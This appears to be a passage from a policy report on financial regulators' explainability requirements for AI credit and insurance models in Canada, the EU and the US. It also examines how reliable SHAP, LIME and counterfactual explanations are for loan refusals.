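Canada has the most explicit guideline of the three countries. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, has finalised the draft that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed. The final guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. It will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, whereas the current version covers only deposit-taking institutions. Like the British text, it sets out expectations and is not a statute.

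OSFI's *Guideline E-23* addresses explainability at almost every stage of a model's life. Before building an AI model, the people responsible for it should consider how much explainability they need. The firm's development standards should include explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the applicable regulation and the possible impact on customers. Independent reviewers then evaluate whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. At launch, the firm reviews the requirements again and gives explanations to the people who need them.

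Our lender might decide that for each refusal a loan officer must be able to name the main reasons and check them against the applicant's file. If its reviewers find that officers can do this for 170 of 200 refusals, the lender can improve the explanations, restrict the model to supporting the officers, or approve it with other safeguards. OSFI allows approval despite known weaknesses if there are compensating measures or a justification. A supervisor reading the lender's records can see which standard it set and how far the results fell short.

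The weakness is that the lender chose its own standard. A less ambitious competitor could require only a general list of important inputs, meet that standard every time and appear to perform better. OSFI can question such a choice because it expects institutions to manage model risk more intensively when the risk is greater, but it has not published a minimum standard for explanations.

OSFI deliberately kept *Guideline E-23* neutral about the type of model. In the accompanying letter, it answered a question about generative AI by saying that its outcomes and principles "do not vary based on the algorithmic approach to modeling". This is the opposite of the American footnote. Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy model risk management* also notes that the guideline does not prohibit any specific modelling approach. Firms may set extra requirements for a particular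 type of model, but only in addition to those based on risk.

Companies asked for leniency on bought-in systems, but OSFI made no exception for third-party black boxes or for suppliers that refuse to share documentation. It did say that an exceptions policy could allow limited use of a model before validation is complete. For models that keep learning, it left each firm to decide when the model has changed materially. This affects explanations too, because one that reviewers approved in January may no longer describe the model in June.

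### Insurance: meaningful explanations

Insurance supervisors have been more direct about explainability than most bank supervisors. In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published a paper on applying its existing principles to AI. The paper advises national supervisors on what to require but does not bind insurers. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, supervisors should require insurers to give meaningful explanations of their AI systems' outcomes, especially where the systems materially affect customers or solvency or help to meet legal requirements.

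The IAIS also describes what an insurer can do when explanation is difficult. It can use only simple systems, or use a complex one just to challenge and refine a traditional model. It can allow a complex system only with tools such as SHAP or LIME, which explains an individual result by fitting a simple model to slightly altered versions of the case. If the risks are high or the tools have limitations, it could choose a simpler model. If a highly complex system cannot reach the "desired level of explainability", which the paper does not specify, the insurer should consider other safeguards, such as human oversight, and document them.

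In the paper's example, a customer might learn that driving history accounted for 40 per cent of the influence on his premium, the type of vehicle for 30 per cent and location for 20 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent could be several trivial inputs, or a single one that the customer could prove wrong. Whoever sets a threshold would have to decide whether the insurer may leave that 10 per cent out of the explanation.

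The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU body that coordinates insurance supervision, followed with an opinion in August 2025. It is addressed to national supervisors and interprets existing insurance law for AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, such as those for pricing car insurance or handling claims. EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain outcomes meaningfully and to adapt the explanation to the recipient. It expects more when the risk is higher but, like the IAIS, sets no minimum. Dutch insurers should probably take the opinion seriously, since DNB and the AFM are among the supervisors it addresses.

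### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is binding law and applies its strictest transparency duties to uses on its high-risk list. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems that assess risk and set prices for people in life and health insurance. The credit category exempts fraud detection and does not cover models that score only companies.

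Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to make it "sufficiently transparent" for the deployer, the firm that uses it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions on matters such as accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, these must describe what the system can do to help explain its output. If our lender built its own credit model, it is both provider and deployer, and must write instructions that its loan officers can use.

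The article does not prescribe a type of system or a method of explanation, so the lender may keep its model of five hundred trees if its staff can interpret the results properly. But "sufficiently" leaves the amount of explanation undefined, just as "meaningfully" does in insurance. The article deals with the firm using the system, while Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation.

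The Act may still provide a method of proof through the technical standards that European standards bodies are writing for high-risk systems. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. If one of these standards specified how to test whether deployers can interpret a credit score, lenders could use that test.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because these standards were delayed. The new date would be 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and insurance pricing. The 2026 amendments appear to have made that the fixed date, which would leave lenders and insurers about another year to prepare.

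### Which gap is real?

| Text | Legal force | What it covers on explanation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Guidance; non-compliance alone brings no criticism | Interpretability measures, as one option for validators | None |
| PRA, SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation | Explainability, as an optional factor in rating complexity | None |
| OSFI, E-23 (from May 2027) | Supervisory expectation | Explainability, at most stages of a model's life | Each firm sets its own |
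| IAIS paper | Advice to supervisors | Meaningful explanation of outcomes | None |
| EIOPA opinion | Guidance to supervisors under existing law | Meaningful explanation of outcomes | None |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Binding law, with a postponed start | Output that the deployer can interpret | "Sufficiently transparent", without a measure |

Most large banks and insurers in these jurisdictions face some expectation that they understand and can account for their models, and Dutch firms also have a general duty of controlled business operations. The claim that no applicable framework exists is therefore too strong. However, the expectation does not cover some cases, such as generative AI in the US, or UK lenders without an approved capital model. It is also often weak, since only the AI Act makes explanation an explicit legal requirement.

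Almost no bank or insurance rules say how much explanation is enough, partly because explainability comes in degrees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a supervisor's verdict may be "yes, to a certain extent", and that the acceptable level depends on the context and on who is assessing. They also observe that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences. A regulator could at least name the audience for each use without setting a numerical threshold. Canada's approach partly makes up for the missing threshold by requiring firms to write down a standard that a supervisor can then dispute.

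The missing method of proof is the harder problem, because a threshold is of little use if no one can check whether it has been met. A rule could require, for example, that a lender correctly identify the four most influential inputs in 95 per cent of refusals. This would be harder to check than an accuracy target. A lender can measure accuracy by waiting to see which borrowers repay, but it has no comparable record of the model's true reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say one limit of current methods is that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

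SHAP, LIME and similar techniques assume that a model's inputs are unrelated to one another, or at least uncorrelated. In lending they seldom are, because people with higher incomes also tend to have higher rents and larger balances. In its slides, the PRA warned that the techniques can then rank the inputs wrongly and are "likely to mislead" about how an AI model behaves. The IAIS suggests these same techniques as a possible condition for using complex systems, although it too recognises that they have limitations. An insurer could follow the IAIS's suggestion and still fail to convince a supervisor who shares the PRA's doubts.

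An outsider can already test a model's documentation by trying to rebuild the model from it, and a lender can rerun an explanation method to see whether it gives the same answer twice. Reviewers can give loan officers a sample of files and count how often the officers interpret the score correctly. For our lender's model of five hundred trees, these tests can expose a bad explanation, but none can yet establish that the four reasons on a refusal letter were the ones that most affected the decision.

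## What must a customer be told, whatever system made the decision?

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused. The rule predates the use of large ensembles of decision trees to score loans, and it is probably the clearest example of a duty to explain that leaves the choice of system to the firm. European data protection law contains a similar duty, and the EU's highest court recently ruled on how good the explanation must be.

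### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. In 1976, Congress added a requirement that lenders give reasons for refusing credit. It expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to give reasons, and it wanted applicants to be able to improve their finances or correct a lender's mistake. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant missed the required score is not enough.

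The CFPB's official interpretation of these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the notice must mention it. If an employee made the decision, the reasons must come from what that employee reviewed. If a single factor triggers an automatic refusal, as with Earnest's alleged Knock-Out Rule, the lender must name that factor.

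Lenders otherwise don't have to disclose much. The CFPB considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can cite "length of residence," for example, without saying that she hadn't lived there long enough.

The interpretation also accepts several ways of selecting the reasons from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The results can differ, as in this invented scorecard with a cut-off of 60 points:

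| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 (15 more) | 27 (17 more) |
| Existing debts | 15 | 25 (10 more) | 35 (20 more) |
| Time at current address | 5 | 12 (7 more) | 14 (9 more) |

Under the first comparison, the main reason for the refusal is her short time in the job, and under the second, it is her debts. Both comparisons are acceptable, as is any other method with "substantially similar" results. A model of five hundred trees doesn't assign points to each factor, so our lender would need a post hoc method, and it is not obvious what that method's results would have to be similar to.

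### Complexity is no excuse

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that the duty to give reasons applies to all credit decisions, whatever the technology. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and its failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check their accuracy, which might be impossible for some models.

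A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerns the sample form that comes with Regulation B. The form lists 23 reasons for refusal and leaves one field open, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Lenders may not tick the nearest reason if it isn't the real one. The circular gives the example of a lender whose algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession. Giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that her profession mattered because of what it implied about her future income. Similarly, a lender that cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops should probably name the type of shop, not just write "purchasing history".

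Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, among 67 guidance documents counted in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB gave general reasons. It wanted to issue guidance only where doing so reduced the burden on firms, and it was cutting back its enforcement. It did not criticise either circular's reasoning, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

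The duty still applies. As the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, pointed out (NCLC (2025)), the withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official interpretations. Most of what the circulars said follows from those texts. The main loss is the explicit statement that a lender must give up a model if it cannot establish the reasons for the model's decisions. A court would now have to infer that requirement.

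The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, lists three subjects of the amendment: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not list notices of refusal, which the CFPB's own summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still includes among the topics the regulation covers.

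The amendments do affect what an applicant can do with the reasons she is given. The regulation now says that ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning harm from a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others without a good business reason. A refused applicant may learn that her college's default rate counted against her, as it allegedly did for applicants at Earnest, but she has lost one federal argument for challenging it. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over all three changes on 29 October 2026. Separately, the CFPB removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, so the authorities will have less to compare.

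Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). ECOA already requires lenders to give reasons, but a refused applicant has no way of checking whether they are true, so the audits would add more than the guaranteed explanation.

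From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data that the AI used, and let her correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (*Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, PYMNTS, 2026). For our lender, this could mean showing a customer a list of two hundred values. She could use it to find a wrong address or a debt that isn't hers, but it would not tell her which values mattered. These duties also apply only when AI is used, whereas Regulation B treats a loan officer and a neural network alike.

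### What European law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in every sector, so it protects insurance customers as well as borrowers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

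Article 15 of the GDPR lets a customer request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Only the regulation's preamble, which is not binding by itself, mentions an explanation of the individual decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation at all.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who owes this information. Its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its clients made the decisions. The German court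 hearing her case saw that if this argument succeeded, she could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the lender didn't have the information to give one.

The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling rested on the German court's factual finding that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A score's legal status therefore depends on how lenders use it, not on the mathematics behind it. The student turned down by twelve lenders because of one supplier's fraud score might have a claim against that supplier, if the lenders followed the score closely enough. The case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption permitted such scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. The judgment also left open how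 much information the applicant could demand, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

### Why a formula was not enough

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what a customer must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

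An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done its duty. A second court appointed an expert to determine what the agency should hand over. The expert asked for the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value the customer was given for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, so that the result could be checked.

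The CJEU instead recognised that the customer has a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used, and the firm must explain this however complex its system is. The Court reasoned that the purpose of the right is to let her contest the decision, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

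The Court also suggested that the Austrian court might find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This suggestion applied to profiling of this kind and did not set a minimum standard for all automated decisions. Because the explanation has to cover what the agency actually did, Dun & Bradstreet had to account for any difference between the good score it sent her and the assessment that led to the refusal.

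Austrian law normally denied people access to information if it would reveal a firm's business secrets. The Court held that EU law precludes such a blanket exclusion. A firm that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The customer may therefore receive only a short explanation, even if a judge has examined the formula behind it.

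### Two newer rights

A firm can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result and then arguing that the machine did not decide alone. The SCHUFA ruling limits this argument for scores that lenders follow almost automatically. Two newer laws avoid the problem because they also cover decisions that are not fully automated.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a firm bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, including those for credit scoring and insurance pricing. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the firm for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Its start date is less clear. The Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk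 rules did not cover the chapter containing Article 86, but applicants may be able to make little use of the right until the classification of credit scoring as high-risk takes effect.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. Member states must apply its rules from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, with its logic and risks, and a review of the decision. If the lender refuses her application, it must also tell her about the automated processing and her right to a human assessment. Because this is a directive, she relies on her own country's legislation implementing it.

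### One refusal in Ohio and in Utrecht

Suppose our lender operates in both places and refuses an applicant called Anna. Its model puts her chance of default at 9.4 per cent, above the limit of 8 per cent. Anna has never missed a payment, but the model associates paying rent late in the month with default, and she pays hers on the 27th because her salary arrives on the 25th. Her debts and three recent credit applications also raised the estimate.

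| | Inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio: notice of refusal under Regulation B | "Unsatisfactory payment history." | "Day of the month on which you pay rent. Amount of existing debts. Number of recent credit applications." |
| Utrecht: answer to a request under the GDPR | The code of all five hundred trees, or "We weighted your data equally." | "We used your application form, your credit record and a year of payments from your account. The day on which you pay rent, your debts of 11,000 euros and your three recent credit applications raised your estimated risk most. With debts of 8,000 euros we would have approved the loan. You can ask an employee to review this decision and tell us why you disagree." |

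The inadequate Ohio notice gives the closest reason listed on a form, but that reason is false. Anna might look for a missed payment that never happened. The adequate version is accurate, but she has to guess whether the lender prefers rent to be paid early or late in the month. In Utrecht, she learns what would have changed the outcome, and she can tell the reviewer when her salary arrives.

The Utrecht answer is not better in every respect. The lender might be tempted to shorten it to the sentence about debts of 8,000 euros, which would be true and useful. The lender would also have to tell Anna that it had used her account data, but the CJEU did not clearly require it to say that the rent date weighed most. Regulation B, by contrast, does not allow a lender to omit a principal reason. It is also unclear how much detail a Dutch court would demand, since the CJEU left national courts to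 apply its test.

### A useful answer from an unsound model

These requirements don't force the lender to give up its five-hundred-tree model. "Unsatisfactory payment history" would be just as false coming from a scorecard, and a scorecard's formula could be just as useless to Anna. The CJEU was able to judge an explanation by what the recipient can do with it, without first deciding which systems a credit agency may use. This is good evidence that a technology-neutral duty to explain can work in law, at least where the audience and purpose are clear.

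An examiner can also partly check the kind of explanation the Court suggested by entering debts of 8,000 euros, leaving Anna's other data unchanged, and seeing whether the model approves her. It is much harder to verify whether the rent date was a principal reason.

Explaining a decision to a customer can expose faults that the lender missed. If the lender showed the self-employed borrowers the zero income that a faulty data feed had recorded for them, they would notice the error at once. A notice that gave only "income" as the reason might not alert them, but enough complaints could lead someone to check the feed.

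Most of the risk to the lender itself comes from the applications it accepts. Suppose it refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants. Those 3,000 can get reasons, and some will object, but the 7,000 who get loans have little cause to ask why. If the model treats mortgage rates of 3 and 6 per cent identically, it will accept some borrowers who cannot afford their payments, and the lender will find out only when they default, even if every refusal letter is accurate.

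A model can also discriminate even when each reason given for a decision is true. Anna's letter does not show that tenants with irregular pay are rejected four times as often as other applicants with the same repayment record. Someone has to compare the groups to find this, and no single applicant has the data to do so.

Supervisors could still learn from a sample of these letters by rerunning the model to test their claims and looking for reasons that appear unexpectedly often. But to judge whether the lender controls its credit risk, DNB would also need to know how the model behaves across the whole portfolio, including the loans it approved. The data protection authority examining Anna's complaint has no particular reason to ask about that.

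## What can today's explanation methods show, and what can they not?

Our lender told Anna that her rent payment date, her debts and her recent credit applications had raised her estimated risk most. The lender needed a post hoc method to produce that list. The best-known methods are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. They can reveal things that an accuracy test misses, such as a model's dependence on phone calls to borrowers who have already fallen behind. But the main reason for a refusal can change with the settings the firm has to choose and, with some models, when the firm runs the same software again.

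### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP takes the difference between one applicant's estimate and a typical estimate and divides it among the inputs. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

An invented model uses two factors, high debt and a short credit history, to predict an applicant's chance of default. It predicts 10 per cent for an applicant with neither factor, 14 per cent with high debt only, 12 per cent with a short history only, and 26 per cent with both. For an applicant with both, SHAP has to divide the 16-point increase from 10 to 26 per cent between the two factors.

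The contribution of debt depends on when one adds it. If debt comes first, it raises the estimate from 10 to 14, which is 4 points. If it comes after the short history, it raises the estimate from 12 to 26, which is 14 points. Shapley's solution is to average over the possible orders, so debt gets ½(4 + 14) = 9 points and history gets ½(2 + 12) = 7. For any number of inputs, the contribution of input *i* is:

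$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any combination of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the average prediction when the model has only the applicant's values for the inputs in *S*. The part in square brackets is the change in the average prediction when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, each fraction is ½.

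*Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions* (Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, 2022), a working paper from the Spanish central bank, lists four properties that only the Shapley value formula combines. The inputs' contributions add up to the total. Two inputs that always add the same amount get the same contribution, and an input that never changes the prediction gets zero. If one model is the sum of two others, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two models.

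The proof gives SHAP a firm mathematical basis, but the formula still splits joint effects equally by convention. Debt alone adds 4 points, a short history alone adds 2, and having both adds another 10, of which the formula gives each factor half. A loan officer might object that the debt is only dangerous because the history is so short, and no one could refute her using the model's predictions.

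SHAP has two practical problems with real models. First, with two hundred inputs, the number of combinations for each input has sixty digits, so most versions of SHAP try only a sample. (TreeSHAP, a faster variant for tree models, largely avoids this.) Second, most models can't make a prediction when inputs are missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from a group of other people, called the comparison group or background data. If the inputs are correlated, this can create very unlikely applicants, such as someone who earns 1,500 euros a month and pays 2,400 in rent. The training data may include no one like that, yet the model's estimates for such people count towards the explanation.

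### One decision, two main reasons

In the example, the 10 per cent for "neither factor" depends on the comparison group. Suppose the lender used applicants under 30, who mostly have small debts and fairly short credit histories. It could just as well have used its existing customers, who have larger debts and longer histories:

| | Compared with applicants under 30 | Compared with existing customers |
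|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk with neither of her factors | 10% | 6% |
| With her debt only | 14% | 9% |
| With her credit history only | 12% | 17% |
| With both | 26% | 26% |
| Contribution of debt | ½(4 + 14) = 9 points | ½(3 + 9) = 6 points |
| Contribution of history | ½(2 + 12) = 7 points | ½(11 + 17) = 14 points |

The model, the applicant and the decision are the same, but the main reason is now her credit history. Both calculations are correct, but one explains why she looks riskier than other young applicants, and the other why she looks riskier than the bank's existing customers. A requirement to provide Shapley values is therefore not a definite standard on its own. A regulator would also have to set the comparison group, or require the lender to state and justify its choice. American lenders face a similar choice when they select reasons from a scorecard.

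*On Machine Learning models explainability in the banking sector* (García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno, 2025) found this effect in a real credit risk database, where the explanation of one client's score could change considerably with the rest of the portfolio. A customer could therefore receive new reasons although nothing about her had changed, and two banks using the same commercial model could give her different reasons. The paper also found that two common versions of SHAP gave very similar results even with correlated inputs. This is mildly reassuring given the PRA's warning about correlation, although both versions could be wrong in the same way.

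### LIME and counterfactuals

LIME approximates how the model scores files similar to one applicant's. For Anna, the software might make five thousand altered copies of her file, with slightly different debts, rent dates and so on, and have the model score each one. It would then fit a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to the copies most like her file. The formula might use five of the two hundred inputs and show that each extra 1,000 euros of debt adds 0.3 points to her risk.

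*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the user has to choose how many inputs the formula may contain. The user also has to choose how far the copies may differ from the original. This distance matters because a model made of trees changes its predictions in steps. Suppose the model lowers its estimate for Anna, who owes 11,000 euros, only when her debts fall below 10,000. If the copies vary by up to 500 euros, LIME's formula will show that debt has no effect. If they vary by up to 5,000, it will show her risk rising gradually with debt, which is also wrong. The lender can at least measure how closely the formula matches the model's scores on the copies, and a supervisor should ask for that figure.

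A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as the lower debts in the lender's answer to Anna. The software tries changes to the applicant's file until the estimate falls below the cut-off, then looks for the smallest change that works. An examiner can check the result without choosing a comparison group.

Often several changes would work. With a cut-off of 15 per cent, the applicant in the two-factor example (measured against applicants under 30) could get her loan with a lower debt, which brings her to 12 per cent, or with a longer credit history, which brings her to 14. To decide which change is smaller, somebody has to choose how many euros of debt equal a year of credit history. A lender may sensibly report only changes that the customer can make, but the explanation may then never mention her postcode, however much it counted against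 her. A supervisor who suspects discrimination would do better to alter only the postcode in a sample of files and count how many decisions change.

The firm needs other tools to explain the model's behavior across a whole portfolio. It can average the absolute values of each input's SHAP contributions over all applicants. It can also use permutation importance, which shuffles one input among the applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses. A large loss means the model relies heavily on that input, but doesn't show whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk.

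| Method | Evidence for a supervisor | What the firm must specify |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for one applicant | How far each input moved her estimate away from that of a comparison group | Comparison group, number of samples |
| SHAP averaged over a portfolio | Which inputs move the estimates most overall | The same, plus the portfolio and its date |
| Permutation importance | Which inputs the model needs for its accuracy | Test data, measure of accuracy |
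| LIME | Which inputs matter for small changes to one applicant's file | How to alter the file, number of inputs in the formula |
| Counterfactual | A change that would have reversed the decision | Which inputs may change, how to compare changes |

None of these methods can show that a pattern makes sense. SHAP might correctly show that the date Anna pays rent added two points to her estimate, but somebody at the lender still has to find out whether people who pay on the 27th default more often, and why.

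### Will the same explanation come back?

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment on whether SHAP gives the same explanation each time it is run. The researchers trained several kinds of model on public datasets, including one with 45,000 borrowers and ten inputs. For each of 9,000 borrowers, they then ran SHAP five times on the same model, each time with a different sample of 100 people as the comparison group. With one type of neural network, the top-ranked input differed between the two runs in 42.9 per cent of all pairs. A better way of drawing the samples reduced this to 32 per cent.

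The result was much better on German Credit, a small dataset of 988 loans that researchers often use. With the same type of network, the usual leading input came first in about 96 or 97 per cent of runs. The rest of the top three was less stable. Hwang and colleagues show one refused applicant whose top three reasons in one run were all different from those in another. The model classified her as a bad risk with high confidence, so the instability is not limited to borderline cases.

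The contributions themselves barely changed between runs, but the rankings changed because several inputs had almost equal contributions and a tiny shift could reorder them. If two inputs contribute 3.1 and 3.0 points, a lender that calls only the larger one the main reason claims more precision than it has. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method repeatedly and reporting how much the results vary. This can be slow, since one run over the 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Our lender could save most of that time with TreeSHAP, but it would still have to choose a comparison group.

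Explanations can also change because the model does. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 gradient-boosted models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, varying only the random starting point. All the models performed about equally well. Credit limit was the most important input in 96 models and the second most important in the other four. But the latest bill ranked third in 56 models and the latest payment in 29, and one lower-ranked input took 25 different ranks, between 15th and 61st. A standard measure of agreement between the rankings was still 0.98 out of 1, so agreement can be high overall even when some ranks vary widely. These portfolio-wide rankings suggest that a supervisor can usually trust the top one or two inputs, but should not read much into a move from 20th place to 30th after the annual retraining.

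*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports stability scores for LIME on the German Credit dataset, with higher scores being better. A random forest scored 0.791, while gradient-boosted models built with CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM scored 0.713, 0.654 and 0.636. If a regulator required a score of at least 0.7, the CatBoost model would pass and the other two gradient-boosted models would fail, so even a standard written for "gradient-boosted models" would cover systems that behave rather differently.

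A firm might also find that a method designed for its type of model is more robust. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), both SHAP and LIME fell below the researchers' robustness threshold of 0.50 when applied to a neural network on two financial datasets. DeepLIFT, which traces a prediction back through the layers of a neural network, did much better. A rule requiring SHAP would have kept a firm from using the more robust method.

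### Do the methods find the right reasons?

An explanation can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong, and disagreement between methods about the same data is one sign of this. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), LIME's ten most important inputs for German Credit included only six of the ten that SHAP selected. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that one method may not be informative enough for a complex model and that supervisors may need to require several. Using several methods seems sensible for finding suspicious inputs, because an examiner can investigate any input that either method identifies. It helps less with a refusal letter, because if SHAP ranks debt first and LIME ranks income first, the lender still has to pick one. It may be tempted to pick the one that attracts fewer complaints.

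To find out which method is right, researchers need data with a known answer. Alonso-Robisco and Carbó therefore created 250 loan datasets, each with 50,000 to 150,000 applicants and 45 to 100 inputs, and set how strongly each input was related to default. (A version of their study appeared in *Computational Economics* in 2025.) They trained a gradient-boosted model and a neural network on every dataset and compared how the explanations ranked the inputs with the true ranking. A score of 1 meant the two rankings were identical.

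| Average score | Whole ranking | Mostly the top ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, gradient-boosted model | 0.897 | 0.663 |
| Permutation importance, gradient-boosted model | 0.861 | 0.564 |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.840 | 0.558 |
| Permutation importance, neural network | 0.836 | 0.555 |

Alonso-Robisco and Carbó consider the results for gradient-boosted models remarkably good, given how much noise they had added to the data. But the scores are lowest for the top inputs, which matter most in a refusal letter. On the worst dataset, SHAP's score for those inputs was only 0.337. In a dataset with 76 inputs, SHAP identified the most important one but ranked the second and third most important 10th and 15th.

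The results might be worse on real credit data, because the invented inputs were almost uncorrelated. But the test may also understate how accurate the explanation methods are. The researchers knew which inputs mattered in the data, but not which ones each model had learned to use. If a model made little use of the second most important input, a faithful explanation of that model should rank it low, and this test would count that as a mistake. This may partly explain why SHAP scored worse on the neural networks, which also predicted default less accurately.

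### Checks a supervisor can ask for

The simplest check is repeatability. The lender reruns the method on a few hundred refusals with new random samples and counts how often the main reasons change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that third parties could also run such tests. Frequent changes are a good reason to reject the explanation, but consistency proves little, because a firm can make a method more stable without making it more accurate. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random comparison group with a condensed summary of the data, the runs agreed much better. However, for a decision tree, the top three inputs then differed substantially from those calculated with the full data in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent with random samples.

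Another check uses a **known-answer model**. Our lender still has its old scorecard, which just adds up points. For each input, the correct SHAP contribution to the score is the applicant's points minus the comparison group's average, and the software should reproduce it. An examiner could also plant a rule in a copy of the new model, for example by adding 5 points to the estimated risk of everyone with a prepaid phone. If a fifth of the comparison group has such a phone, the phone's contribution for an applicant who has one should rise by 4 points. Such tests can expose faulty software or too small a sample. They reveal less about complicated interactions among the original two hundred inputs, because nobody knows the right answer for those.

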